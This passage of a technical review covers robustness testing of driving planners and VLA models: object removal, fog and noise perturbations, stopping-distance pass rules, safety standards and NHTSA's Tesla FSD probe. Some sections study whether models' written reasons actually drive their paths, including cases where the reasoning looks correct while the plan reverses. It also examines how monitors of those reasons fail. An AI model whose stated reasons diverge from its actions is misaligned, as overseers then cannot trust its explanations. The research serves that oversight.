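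The usual open-loop measure would have missed all this. Removing the pedestrian changed the planners' average path error by at most 0.07 m.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* also contains a rare test of how well such findings hold in another city. The researchers used 88 frames recorded in Boston to fix seven predictions about the planners before calculating the results for 148 frames from Singapore. Four predictions held. The order of the planners by planned distance was nearly the same in both cities (rank correlation 0.90), but only 60% of the individual values fell within the ranges estimated in Boston. A small test like this may therefore rank planners correctly for a new city without predicting how strongly each will respond there.

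### Removing an object before the image exists

A simulator can leave out an object before it draws the picture, so the planner has no covering patch to react to. *Pictura* (Yin, Ramzi and colleagues, 2026) removed objects this way more than 88,000 times in 16 scenes and recorded how each removal changed the probability of braking in a planner that sees only rendered camera images. The change in braking probability shrank as other objects hid more of the removed road user, and reached zero when the road user was completely hidden.

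That zero has to occur if the method works, because deleting an invisible object leaves the images identical. It is still a useful check that the removal leaves no trace, which a mask on a photograph would fail. A second planner, which received the exact positions of all road users as numbers, did respond to the hidden ones. This simulator draws cars and people as plain coloured boxes, so the results may not hold for photographs.

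Cercola and colleagues used the more detailed CARLA simulator to draw each scene twice, with and without a stationary obstacle 8 to 30 m ahead. In these scenes, a decoder could find the obstacle in Alpamayo 1.5's internal representation, but 58.1% of the model's plans across 144 scenes still ran into the space the obstacle occupied. When the obstacle was 8 m ahead, most plans braked almost to a stop, but too late.

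Some of those failures were unavoidable. Even when the path generator received the obstacle's exact position, which had ended the collisions in the closed-loop test, 14.5% of the plans still hit the obstacle, all in scenes where it was only 8 m away. With that information, the same generator could have avoided about three quarters of the original failures.

The plans in *Beyond the Leaderboard* were open-loop, so a planner might have reacted a moment later. For Alpamayo 1.5, at least, a later reaction seems unlikely to be enough to avoid a collision. Cercola and colleagues placed a stationary vehicle 40 m ahead in 24 reconstructed street scenes and let the model replan as it approached. The share of drives with a frontal collision was 54 percentage points higher than in the same scenes without the vehicle. Gentle braking of 0.35 to 1.4 m/s² would have been enough to stop.

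If removing an object barely changes the plan, the test doesn't show whether the network perceived the object poorly or failed at a later stage. A decoder can extract information about the object from the network, but the planner may never use that information.

### Choosing the objects without rigging the test

A removal test can also go wrong in the choice of objects. In *CADET*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether planners depend on things that can't affect the drive, such as a mailbox beside the road. They deleted entries from the planner's internal list of detected objects instead of editing pixels. To determine which objects could physically matter, they used a relevance score based mainly on each object's position, speed and type.

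One simple repair is to delete every object with a low relevance score before the planner runs. The obvious test, deleting the low-relevance objects and checking that the plan stays the same, can't show whether this repair works, because the repair has already deleted them. With the repair, all four versions of a toy planner got a perfect stability score of 1.00, and they would have done so however badly the relevance score had been designed.

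The researchers replaced this circular test with two independent ones. The score was 0.994 when they chose irrelevant objects from the known layout of the simulated scene, and 0.993 when they inserted a new irrelevant object. The difference is small here, partly because the repair deleted 67% of all objects, which leaves little for a planner to respond to. For a more selective repair on a toy planner that relied heavily on irrelevant objects, the circular test gave a score of 0.99 and the inserted-object test gave 0.92.

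A tester working with photographs can make a similar mistake by masking 50 objects in each scene, keeping the one that moves the plan most, and reporting that the planner responds strongly to it. The largest of 50 changes will look like a strong response even if all of them are noise. The tester should choose the objects in advance, from a map or labelled distances, or choose them on one set of scenes and measure the response on another.

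*CADET* audited SparseDrive, a published end-to-end planner, on 81 nuScenes frames. Deleting a relevant road user changed the plan about nine times as much, on average, as deleting an irrelevant one. *CADET* also reports that the most influential irrelevant object in each frame mattered as much as an average relevant one. This second comparison is weak because each frame contained about 40 irrelevant objects, so it compares the largest of about 40 values with an average.

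On real frames, nobody knows for certain which objects are irrelevant, so Guo and colleagues could use only the circular score. It rose from 0.887 to 0.896 after their selective repair, and they treat this increase as an upper limit on the true effect. Pasting a new, harmless object into the photographs would test the effect independently, but the test would need a control for the pasted pixels themselves.

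## Whether a model's stated reasons stay tied to its driving when images degrade

Many VLAs write out a reason before they plan a path, such as "slow down because the car ahead is braking". If fog hides the car ahead, the reason might change to "keep going because the lane is clear", and a monitor that compares the two reasons could raise an alarm. This works only if errors in the reason and errors in the path occur together.

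Priyadershi and Frtunikj tested whether Alpamayo R1's stated reasons stay tied to its driving by running it on 1,996 driving clips, with the original images and under eight perturbations. The perturbations were darkening, brightening, light fog, heavy fog, and Gaussian noise at four strengths. Gaussian noise adds a random amount to every pixel value, and its σ measures the typical size of that amount, not the width of a blur. They didn't test blur or occlusion.

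The model's ADE on clean images was 2.00 m. The last column below gives the share of clips in which the planned path moved past the study's 5 m threshold:

| Perturbation | Rise in ADE | Explanations changed | Paths past the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, σ = 10 | 0.01 m | 18.1% | 18.8% |
| Light fog | 0.06 m | 16.9% | 18.1% |
| Brightened | 0.06 m | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Heavy fog | 0.09 m | 33.8% | 47.3% |
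| Noise, σ = 30 | 0.07 m | 35.0% | 48.5% |
| Darkened | 0.05 m | 39.0% | 51.7% |
| Noise, σ = 50 | 0.15 m | 45.4% | 61.0% |
| Noise, σ = 70 | 0.30 m | 52.7% | 70.6% |

Most of the effect does not show up in ADE. Heavy fog raised ADE by less than 5%, yet it changed a third of the explanations and moved nearly half of the paths past the threshold. In Priyadershi and Frtunikj's figures, darkening moved more paths past the threshold than heavy fog did. This contradicts their interpretation that darkening changes the explanation while the path stays close to the original.

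ADE rose most in scenes where the car had to obey a stop signal (by up to 0.36 m) or follow another vehicle (0.34 m). Following a vehicle had been the model's most accurate task on clean images. In one example, the model switched from keeping its distance to the car ahead to keeping its lane, and its stated reason, "no critical agent needs attention", was worded as confidently as before.

### What a deviation of 21.8 m means

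The main finding comes from pooling all 15,968 perturbed runs. The path deviated from the clean-image path by an average of 21.8 m in the 5,443 runs where the explanation changed and 4.1 m in the other 10,525.

Like the 5 m threshold, both figures are norms over the whole path, not distances per waypoint:

$$D=\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{64}\lVert \hat p_t^{\,\mathrm{clean}}-\hat p_t^{\,\mathrm{perturbed}}\rVert^2}$$

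If all 64 waypoints shift by the same distance, $D$ is eight times that distance, so the 21.8 m corresponds to about 2.7 m per waypoint and the 4.1 m to about 0.5 m. $D$ can't be an average per waypoint, because its mean over all runs is 10.2 m. The published errors put each path about 2 m from the human driver's path, so two paths can be at most about 4 m apart on average.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj say a deviation above 5 m is enough to carry a car across several lanes at motorway speed. But if the gap between the two paths grows steadily, a $D$ of 5 m means they end about 1.1 m apart after 6.4 seconds. Some of that gap may also be along the road, because the car planned to go faster or slower. None of this changes the ratio of 5.3 between the two groups.

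An explanation counts as changed if even one word differs, ignoring spaces. The rule is this strict because the explanations are only 7 to 30 tokens long and one word can reverse a decision. A common alternative converts each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compares the lists. It gave a similarity above 0.85 for two sentences that described quite different decisions, one to keep a distance from the car ahead and the other to drive on because the road is clear.

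The researchers also report that 98.9% of the changed explanations contain a different action word or object reference. That doesn't prove the decision changed, because "the car ahead" and "the lead vehicle" are different references to the same thing. But the choice of measure hardly affects the main result. The correlation with path deviation was 0.53 for exact matching and −0.54 for similarity of meaning. The second is negative because more similar explanations went with smaller deviations.

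### How often explanations change by chance

Alpamayo R1 chooses its words partly at random. Resetting the seed before every run makes the results repeatable but doesn't show how much more likely the original explanation was than the alternatives. If the model gives "keep distance" a probability of 51% and "keep lane" 49%, a barely visible change in the image could reverse the choice, even though the model's assessment of the scene has hardly changed.

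The study doesn't report how many explanations change when the model is run again on the clean images with a different seed. If that alone changed 15% of them, the 16.9% under light fog would mean little. The nearest evidence is about a later version of the model, Alpamayo 1.5. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that repeated samples at its default setting were often near-duplicates and seldom contradicted one another. This suggests that chance rarely reverses the later model's decisions, but exact matching of the explanations would still count every near-duplicate as a change.

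The random seed could also link the text to the path artificially. Alpamayo R1 generates its path with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise. *Lost in Fog* mentions a seed reset only before each run. If the text and the path draw on the same sequence of random numbers, a longer explanation uses more of them, so the path starts from different noise. The path would then change along with the explanation even if the diffusion model ignored the text. Resetting the seed again between generating the text and generating the path would rule this out.

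### Explanation change as an alarm

Priyadershi and Frtunikj also treated each changed explanation as an alarm and each deviation above 5 m as an unsafe event. About 7,000 of the runs were unsafe by this definition. The alarms caught 65% of the unsafe runs, and 83% of the alarms were correct. Alarms also went off in 10% of the safe runs.

That 83% is less impressive for the strong perturbations, because the alarm is most informative when the images are least degraded. Under the strongest noise, 85% of alarms were correct, but 71% of random alarms would also have been correct, since 71% of the paths had moved past the threshold. Under the mildest noise, 82% were correct, compared with 19% for random alarms. The alarm also caught 79% of unsafe runs under the mildest noise but only 63% under the strongest.

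"Unsafe" here means only that the path changed by more than the threshold. A model that sensibly slows down in fog can be counted as unsafe, while a model about to hit a pedestrian is not if it would have done the same on the clean image.

The alarm also needs a clean image to compare with, which a car in fog doesn't have. If it had one, it could compare the two paths directly. The researchers acknowledge that the alarm isn't ready for use in a car, and suggest comparing explanations from successive frames or training a separate network to recognise suspect ones.

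Karnik and colleagues built a monitor of the second kind for Alpamayo 1.5. It receives the camera images and the words written so far, and estimates whether the finished explanation will be correct. Its estimates matched another AI model's verdicts in 88.9% of 730 cases. But the researchers didn't deliberately degrade the images in this test, and fog that misleads the planner may also mislead the monitor, because both use the same cameras.

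### Driving with the explanation switched off

If the explanation contributes to the path, removing it should change the path. Priyadershi and Frtunikj repeated their tests with the model limited to a single token of text. The average ADE over the clean images and the eight perturbations was 2.33 m, compared with 2.06 m with full explanations. Explanations reduced the error under every condition, and most in lane changes, where the reduction was 0.91 m.

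The 0.27 m difference is larger than the effect of fog, but it doesn't show that the content of the explanation helps. The model normally writes a full sentence before planning, so cutting it off also puts the model in an unfamiliar condition. The researchers say a fairer test would substitute meaningless text of the same length.

Manalu and colleagues ran that comparison on the same model, but they measured how far the path moved, not whether it got worse. Deleting the explanation moved the path 0.22 m further than rewording it did. Replacing it with meaningless text of equal length moved the path only 0.03 m further than rewording did. Some of the benefit in *Lost in Fog* may therefore come from having any text where the explanation usually goes.

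Small differences in these tests also call for caution. For full explanations under noise of σ = 30, *Lost in Fog* reports an ADE of 2.07 m in the main test and 1.97 m in this one. The 0.10 m gap is about as large as the whole effect of heavy fog.

*Lost in Fog* uses blur only as an attempted repair. The researchers tried six image filters, two of them Gaussian blurs, to undo the damage from noise, darkness and fog. None reduced the deviation significantly. The filters seemed to help badly affected clips and harm mildly affected ones, which the researchers attribute partly to smoothing. But clips selected for large deviations will tend to show smaller ones when rerun with some change, and clips selected for small deviations will tend to show larger ones. Rerunning the clips without a filter would show how much of the pattern is due to this selection.

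### Changing the reason while keeping the image

Adding fog is an intervention on the image, so *Lost in Fog* shows that fog changes both the explanation and the path, but not that the explanation affects the path. Fog may alter the model's internal representation of the scene, which then alters both. Some scenes may also be so ambiguous that any disturbance changes both. Priyadershi and Frtunikj describe the link between explanation and path as a correlation.

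Perturbations that changed more explanations also moved the paths further, with a reported correlation of 0.99 across the eight perturbations. But this would also happen if stronger perturbations did more damage to both, so the correlation doesn't show that the model's stated reasons stay tied to its driving either.

A direct test is to edit the explanation and leave the image alone. Song and colleagues found that their model's scores hardly changed when they replaced its images. They also replaced the decision in its written reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene. The open-loop score fell from 92.56 to 92.39 and the closed-loop score from 92.38 to 92.17. A version trained to plan without written reasoning scored 92.58 open-loop and 92.60 closed-loop. As with the replaced images, these scores don't show how far the individual paths moved.

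In another test, they mirrored the car's recorded sideways movement, so that a history of merging left became one of merging right, and kept the images and current speed unchanged. The planned manoeuvre also reversed, but in every case they inspected, the written reasoning still described the correct one, so an alarm based only on the text would have missed the error.

### Edits measured against blank cameras

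Manalu and colleagues measured the movement of the path itself in four models. They fed each model an edited version of its own reasoning, with the same images and seed, and compared the result with a harmless rewording:

$$\Delta_T = D(a_T,a_{\text{self}})-D(a_{\text{paraphrase}},a_{\text{self}})$$

Here $a_{\text{self}}$ is the path planned from the model's own text, $a_T$ is the path after edit $T$, and $D$ is the mean distance between matching waypoints. The subtraction removes the effect of wording alone. The following table expresses the results as a percentage of the movement caused by blanking the cameras:

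| Edit to the reasoning | Alpamayo R1 | Alpamayo 1.5 | AutoVLA | ORION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 7% | 0% | 26% | 7% |
| Meaningless text of equal length | 1% | 3% | 17% | 8% |
| Decision taken from another scene | 2% | 14% | 4% | 1% |
| Decision negated with a fixed template | 3% | 18% | 1% | 4% |
| Decision rewritten by a language model | 15% | 19% | 10% | −1% |

AutoVLA and ORION reacted mostly to whether normal text was present, while Alpamayo 1.5 reacted to what the text said. Alpamayo R1, the model in *Lost in Fog*, reacted strongly to only one of the three changed decisions, and it's unclear why.

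These results allow a rough check on the causal reading of *Lost in Fog*, which found that paths with a changed explanation deviated by about 2.2 m more per waypoint than the others. In the same model, on clips from the same dataset, the most effective edit moved the path by only 0.48 m more than rewording did. Changed text might therefore explain about a quarter of the gap, or somewhat more if the effect of rewording is included. The rest probably comes from causes that change both the text and the path.

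Manalu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and driving are weakly coupled. But Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, call the reasoning of Alpamayo 1.5 "strongly causal". They inserted sentences about a pedestrian or a stopped car into its reasoning while it drove along an empty simulated road. The sentence about a stopped car shortened the next two seconds of the planned path by 0.39 m on average. When that sentence was repeated at every step, the model's vehicle had travelled 20 m less after 5.9 seconds. The effect on Alpamayo R1's planned paths was three to five times weaker.

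The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both find that the meaning of the text affects Alpamayo 1.5 more than R1, but they compare the effect with different things. Blank cameras remove the whole view of the road, so one sentence can hardly have as large an effect. An effect 19% as large is still an average shift of 0.64 m.

Nguyen and colleagues also show that text can change a model's planned path through something other than its meaning, so a changed path doesn't prove that the model follows its stated reasons. One of ORION's own explanations, inserted throughout a drive, shortened the planned path by 0.44 m. Shuffling the explanation's words had almost the same effect (0.43 m), and repeating the single word "depicts" had nearly twice the effect.

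The best evidence that reasoning can matter for safety comes from a test in which Karnik and colleagues used their monitor to steer Alpamayo 1.5 towards better explanations in 888 simulated drives. In the 300 drives where the original model had strayed furthest from the human driver's path, collisions fell from 46 to 32. In the other 588, they rose from 98 to 104. The choice of drives alone probably doesn't explain the improvement in the first group. Drives that went badly tend to go better on any second attempt, but picking the best of four explanations instead left collisions in that group at 46.

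### When the reason and the path disagree

A model's explanation can also change with the scene while its planned path stays the same. Manalu and colleagues digitally removed objects that the models had named in their explanations (164 for Alpamayo R1, 157 for Alpamayo 1.5 and 104 for AutoVLA). The new explanations no longer mentioned the missing objects, which suggests that the text depends on the images, but the planned paths didn't always change. In one case, removing a truck changed Alpamayo 1.5's explanation from nudging right around the truck to nudging left for another vehicle, but the planned path stayed almost the same. The researchers judged these cases by inspection and don't report how often they occurred.

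They also checked whether models that announced a move to the left or right ended up on that side. AutoVLA did in 187 of 202 scenes from one dataset, but Alpamayo 1.5 did in only 71 of 155 and Alpamayo R1 in 59 of 121. The Alpamayo results look no better than guessing, but the test may undercount their matches because it uses the car's sideways position at the end of the path. On a gentle right-hand bend with a radius of 500 m, a car that stays in its lane ends up about 4 m to the right after 64 m, so a half-metre nudge to the left would count as a contradiction. Measuring the position within the lane would fix this.

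The high agreement between AutoVLA's stated reasons and its path doesn't prove that the reasons determine the path either. The path depended little on the content of the text, so the agreement probably comes from information that affects both, such as the driving instruction.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard, under which the text is a faithful account only if the image affects the action through the text alone. The Alpamayo models can't meet this standard because their path generator receives image information directly. That direct access may be useful, since one sentence can't describe the exact shape of a road.

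The same researchers tested Alpamayo 1.5 on 66 street scenes with hazards added by software, such as fires or falling cyclists. According to an AI judge, the model's explanation responded properly to the hazard in 16.9% of cases and its path in 15.4%, but both responded consistently in only 4.6%. That is about three scenes, too few to say much about the link between explanation and path. The low rates for each separately are more serious, although the artificial images may have contributed to them.

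### Swapping explanations between clear and foggy images

None of these studies edited a model's reasons while also degrading its images. Degradation could plausibly either strengthen or weaken the text's influence on the path. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that unfamiliar simulated images weaken the visual side of the Alpamayo models and give the text more influence than usual, and fog might do the same. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest that severe noise disconnects the text from the path, because the model falls back on common phrases while the path generator works from the damaged images. Under their strongest noise, even paths with an unchanged explanation deviated by 8.6 m, or about 1.1 m per waypoint.

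A tester could decide between them by saving the explanations that a model writes for clear and foggy versions of the same scene, then swapping them:

| Image | Explanation from the clear image | Explanation from the foggy image |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Original path | Shows the effect of the text alone |
| Foggy | Shows the effect of the image alone | Path in fog |

All four runs would need the same seed for the path generator, and a reworded explanation would serve as a control. Blur, or a mask over the car ahead, could replace the fog. If substituting the clear-image explanation returns the path in fog most of the way to the original, the fog harms the driving mostly through the text, and correcting the text could make the car safer. If the path hardly moves, a changed explanation may still be a useful warning, but correcting it won't improve the driving.

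## Setting the strength of a perturbation and judging the response in a safety case

A tester who adds fog to an image has to choose how thick to make it and decide what the car should do in it. These choices matter most when the result goes into a safety case, a documented argument that a vehicle is safe enough for a particular use. A planner's pass at fog level 3 does little to support that argument unless it is clear what road conditions level 3 corresponds to and what counted as a pass.

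### Ways to set the strength

Preset severity levels, such as the five in ImageNet-C, are good enough for comparing models on identical images, but not for claims about a particular fog.

Lambertenghi and colleagues set the maximum perturbation strength for their simulator tests by eye, just below the point where they could no longer understand the scene, and spaced their five levels evenly up to it. This answers a common objection to a failed test, that nobody could have driven with such an image. But the limit depends on who is looking and for how long, and someone who can tell that an image shows a street with cars may still miss a child at the far end.

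Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, based their limits on an experiment with about 2,000 people. Participants saw each photograph for a fifth of a second and had to say whether it contained a car. The researchers altered the photographs in eight ways, including defocus blur, frost and Gaussian noise, and collected five answers for every image. To put the different alterations on one scale, they defined visual change as

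$$\Delta_v = 1-\mathrm{VIF}(x,x')$$

where $x$ is the original image and $x'$ the altered one. VIF, or visual information fidelity, estimates how much of the original's information a viewer can still get from the altered version. Changes that people can't see, or that improve the picture, count as zero.

The researchers then looked for the value of $\Delta_v$ at which people became significantly less accurate than they were on the original images. This limit was 0.98 for defocus blur, 0.84 for frost and 0.77 for changes in contrast. They require that a network's accuracy not fall within the range where people's doesn't, so they test it on images altered by any amount up to the limit.

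Under this rule, a network passes only if the test rules out any fall in accuracy with 95% confidence. ResNet50, a standard image classifier, failed for Gaussian noise even though its measured accuracy fell by only 0.45 percentage points. Given the uncertainty in the estimate, the fall could have been as large as about 1.5 points. The rule suits a safety case because it requires evidence that the perturbation does not reduce accuracy.

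These limits don't apply to other images. For frost, the limit was 0.84 on one set of photographs and 0.61 on a much lower-resolution set. A driving test would need a new experiment with road scenes, and probably a harder question than whether there is a car, because people who can recognise a car in a blurred photograph may still misjudge how far away it is. People also crash in fog, so matching human performance may not be enough.

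Physical units connect a test to conditions that someone can measure outside. The following table compares the four methods:

| How the tester sets the strength | What a result can support | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Levels from the software | One model did better than another on the same images | A link to any real condition |
| Strongest image the testers understand | The failures didn't come from unreadable images | A limit that other people would reproduce |
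| Threshold from an experiment with people | The network does or doesn't keep up with people on this task | Thresholds for road scenes, and proof that human performance is safe enough |
| Physical units | The planner responds in a certain way at a stated visibility or sharpness | Proof that the software imitates that condition well |

Visibility in metres is the easiest unit to use, because it determines how quickly contrast fades with distance in the fog model. Rainfall in millimetres per hour is less complete, because the amount of spray a lorry throws up and the number of drops that stay on the glass also depend on the car's speed and its wipers. Dirt needs to be described by its position, opacity and distance from the aperture, as well as the share of the lens it covers.

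For blur, the tester can start from the measured sharpness of a camera. Suppose a new camera keeps half of the contrast in stripes with a 4-pixel period, but after heat has shifted its focus, it keeps half only in stripes with a 10-pixel period. If both blurs are roughly Gaussian, they have a $\sigma$ of 0.75 and 1.87 pixels. Successive Gaussian blurs add as squares, so the tester should blur clear images from this camera with

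$$\sigma=\sqrt{1.87^2-0.75^2}\approx 1.7\ \text{pixels}$$

Tests that follow the IEEE standard for automotive image quality, developed as P2020, can supply such measurements. The standard describes how to test properties such as sharpness, noise, dynamic range, flare and flicker, so that car makers and suppliers measure them in the same way. It doesn't cover how much blur a planner can tolerate.

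### When the plan should change

Most of the tests so far treat a small change in the plan as a good result. That is right only while the car can still see far enough for its speed. At speed $v$, with reaction time $t_r$ and braking deceleration $a$, the car can stop in time if

$$v\,t_r+\frac{v^2}{2a}\ \le\ d_{\text{see}}$$

Here $d_{\text{see}}$ is the distance at which the system reliably detects an obstacle at the given strength of fog or blur. It is shorter for a pedestrian in dark clothes than for a lorry, so the tester should measure it for the hardest-to-detect obstacle the car has to avoid.

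A car travelling at 80 km/h that reacts in one second and can brake at 5 m/s² on a wet road needs about 72 m to stop. If light fog cuts $d_{\text{see}}$ to 120 m, the plan does not need to change. At 50 m, the car has to slow to about 64 km/h. At 10 m, it would have to slow to 22 km/h, which is dangerous on a motorway, so it should hand over to the driver or stop.

The tester can turn this into a separate pass rule for each range:

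| Degradation | Condition | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | The car can stop within $d_{\text{see}}$ at its current speed | The plan stays within the spread of plans for the clean image | It swerves, or brakes for nothing |
| Moderate | It can stop within $d_{\text{see}}$ only at a lower speed that is still reasonable for the road | It slows to that speed and stays in its lane | It keeps its speed, or slows only after an obstacle appears |
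| Severe | No reasonable speed is low enough, or something covers the camera | It recognises the problem, then hands over in time or makes a controlled stop | It carries on, hands over at the last moment, or brakes hard with traffic behind it |

The usual open-loop scores reward the wrong behaviour in the lower two rows. Suppose a human drove at a steady 80 km/h in clear weather, and the tester adds dense fog to the recording. A planner that sensibly brakes at 1.5 m/s² for 6.4 seconds gets an ADE of about 10 m, while one that ignores the fog can get an ADE close to zero.

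A planner could also pass the severe tests by stopping whenever anything looks odd. The tests should therefore include clean and mildly degraded images, and testers should count how often the car slows or hands over control unnecessarily.

Handing over also takes time. If a driver needs five seconds to look up and take control, a car at 100 km/h covers 139 m in the meantime. In fog with a visibility of 100 m, the car would reach a stationary obstacle before the driver was ready, even if the warning came as soon as the obstacle was visible. The warning must therefore be triggered by the fog itself. To test this, the fog has to thicken over a series of frames, as it does when a car drives into a fog bank. The car also has to detect the fog without a clean image for comparison, so the explanation alarm in *Lost in Fog*, which needs one, can't be used in its present form.

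### A pass rule tied to stopping distance

*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses a rule of this kind. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) simulated a car approaching a stop sign at 30 mph (48 km/h), ran five object detectors on its camera images and averaged the detectors' confidence that a stop sign was there. The average had to reach 0.75 before the car was within its stopping distance of the sign, and then stay above that level.

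They calculated stopping distance in metres from the speed $s$ in km/h, the reaction time $r$ in seconds and the friction coefficient $f$ of the road:

$$sd=\frac{s\,r}{3.6}+\frac{s^2}{250f}$$

With a one-second reaction and dry asphalt ($f$ = 0.75), this comes to just under 26 m, and the researchers used 25.55 m. They ran 972 combinations of weather and obstruction, then another 1,056 that included more extreme ones. These are some of the cases they describe:

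| Simulated scene | Average confidence at 25.55 m | Distance at which it passed 0.75 for good |
|---|---|---|
| Clear weather, sign in full view | Above 0.75 | Before 25.55 m |
| Clear weather, parked ambulance partly hiding the sign | About 0 | 13.6 m |
| Heavy rain at night, same ambulance | About 0 | 12.6 m |
| Thick fog and low sun, sign with altered colours and texture | 0.02 | 11–12 m |
| Extreme rain with fog, tree partly hiding the sign | 0.70 | About 8 m |

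The ambulance alone made the detectors fail, and adding rain and darkness delayed detection by only about another metre. It's not clear how much of this reflects a fault in the detectors, because a human driver might not have recognised the half-hidden sign at 25 m either. An experiment like Hu's could test whether a human would.

The requirement that confidence stay high was useful in a test with a real car, where a person partly blocked the sign. At 10 mph, average confidence rose above 0.75 at about 28 m but fell from 0.85 to 0.15 when the car was about 10 m away. It recovered at 7 m, just before the stopping distance of 6 m. A rule that checked confidence only at the stopping distance would have missed the drop. At 25 mph, average confidence was still zero at the stopping distance of 19 m.

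The rule has a serious weakness in rain because the researchers used the dry-road stopping distance in every simulated scene. At their example value for wet asphalt ($f$ = 0.25), the car needs 50.7 m to stop. A car that detected the sign at 25.55 m would pass the test but cross the stop line at about 25 mph. A road with a friction of 0.25 is very slippery, but even at 0.5 the car needs 32 m.

The dry-road figure is also optimistic. The researchers call it the distance for a comfortable stop, but the formula implies a deceleration of over 7 m/s², which is close to emergency braking. At a gentler 3 m/s², the car would need 43 m.

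The rule is harsh in another respect, because if one of the five detectors misses the sign completely, the other four must average 0.94 for the group to pass. The group's average doesn't describe any particular car, since a car that relied on one of those four would have no trouble, while a car that relied on the fifth would drive through.

The pass mark is a distance in metres, but the simulator sets fog density as a percentage, and a setting of 66.67% can't be matched directly to the visibility given in a weather forecast. Vassilev and colleagues want their results to help define the conditions in which an automated car may operate. Before the results could be used that way, someone would have to work out the visibility in metres for each percentage and test whether the planner brakes for a detected sign.

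### What the safety standards ask for

ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. Examples include glare or fog that obscures a camera's view, and a half-hidden sign that a network never learned to recognise. ISO 26262 covers faults in the electronics, so a black image from a dead camera falls mainly under that standard.

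ISO 21448 requires developers to look for triggering conditions, the circumstances that can lead a working system to behave dangerously. They must show that the risk from known conditions is acceptably low and argue that the dangerous situations they haven't thought of are rare enough. The standard sets no minimum visibility or maximum blur, so developers must choose their own criteria and justify them.

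ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for components that use machine learning. Developers have to specify the conditions the component must handle, show that their data represent those conditions, keep test data independent of training data, and keep checking the component once the cars are on the road. If they use the same fog formula for training and testing, the test data are not fully independent, even if the fog is added to different photographs.

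Neither standard accepts a blur test as proof of safety in bad weather, but synthetic tests can help with tasks such as finding triggering conditions. Hu and colleagues chose their perturbations with the help of CV-HAZOP, a checklist of things that can go wrong between a light source and a computer vision system. They judged that 954 of its 1,470 entries could apply to a single altered image. For example, they could trace defocus blur to an entry about the camera's focus, which is a better reason to include it than its availability in the software. They left out entries that involve time, so their selection can't distinguish a fixed spot of mud from one that jumps between frames.

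Synthetic tests can also narrow down where problems start. A developer could test thousands of scenes in synthetic fog at 20 visibilities from 30 to 500 m, find that the planner begins to miss pedestrians at around 120 m, and focus the track tests on visibilities near that value. On a test track or in a fog chamber, engineers can measure the real visibility and put a dummy pedestrian in the road. If the planner detects the dummy at 60 m in synthetic fog but only at 35 m in real fog of the same visibility, the synthetic figure can't go into the safety case unadjusted, however many images it came from.

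Road tests are the best way to find combinations that nobody thought to simulate, but they produce evidence on rare weather slowly. If a car drives for 300 hours in dense fog without a dangerous failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate of such failures in dense fog is about one per 100 hours. If dense fog makes up 0.5% of driving time, collecting those 300 hours takes 60,000 hours on the road.

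### Tesla's crashes in glare, fog and dust

A US investigation shows what can happen when a car doesn't detect that its view has got worse. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road-safety regulator, began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) on 17 October 2024 after reports of four crashes. FSD is a driver-assistance system that relies entirely on cameras and requires the driver to supervise it. NHTSA wanted to assess how well FSD detects and responds to reduced visibility, whether there had been similar crashes, and whether Tesla's software updates had made a difference.

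By the end of the first phase in March 2026, the investigation covered nine crashes, one of them fatal. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), FSD either failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar conditions. In each of these, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

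Tesla had developed a system for detecting degraded camera views when it began to phase out radar in 2021. It started work on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA believes Tesla may have under-reported crashes because limits in the company's data and labelling prevented it from identifying them consistently.

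On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles and added six recent incidents that may be related. The trucking magazine *Land Line* explains in *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* that such an upgrade means the regulator has found enough to suggest a real and significant safety problem. NHTSA has not yet found that the cars are defective.

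The regulator's questions to Tesla would make a good outline for a test. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, it asks in which conditions FSD stays engaged, in which it hands over to the driver, and which it can't recognise at all. For conditions in which FSD hands over, Tesla has to give the time between each of these steps:

- the obstruction coming into view and the system recognising it;
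- recognition and the decision to stay engaged or disengage;
- first detection and any alert to the driver;
- the alert and the system disengaging.

A tester could measure the same intervals with synthetic fog that thickens from frame to frame. NHTSA also asks for the greatest distance at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, along with the visibility or fog density in each case. A tester needs those distances for $d_{\text{see}}$.

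In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA also asks what testing supported that decision, how many examples of fog, glare and dust were in the detection software's training and test data, and how often the software missed real degradation or raised a false alarm. It also asks whether public statements such as Elon Musk's "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" are accurate.

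Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. In mid-October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the engineering analysis as ongoing. Outsiders can check little of the evidence so far. Land Line looked at the 55 documents in the public file after the upgrade, and nearly all were fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.
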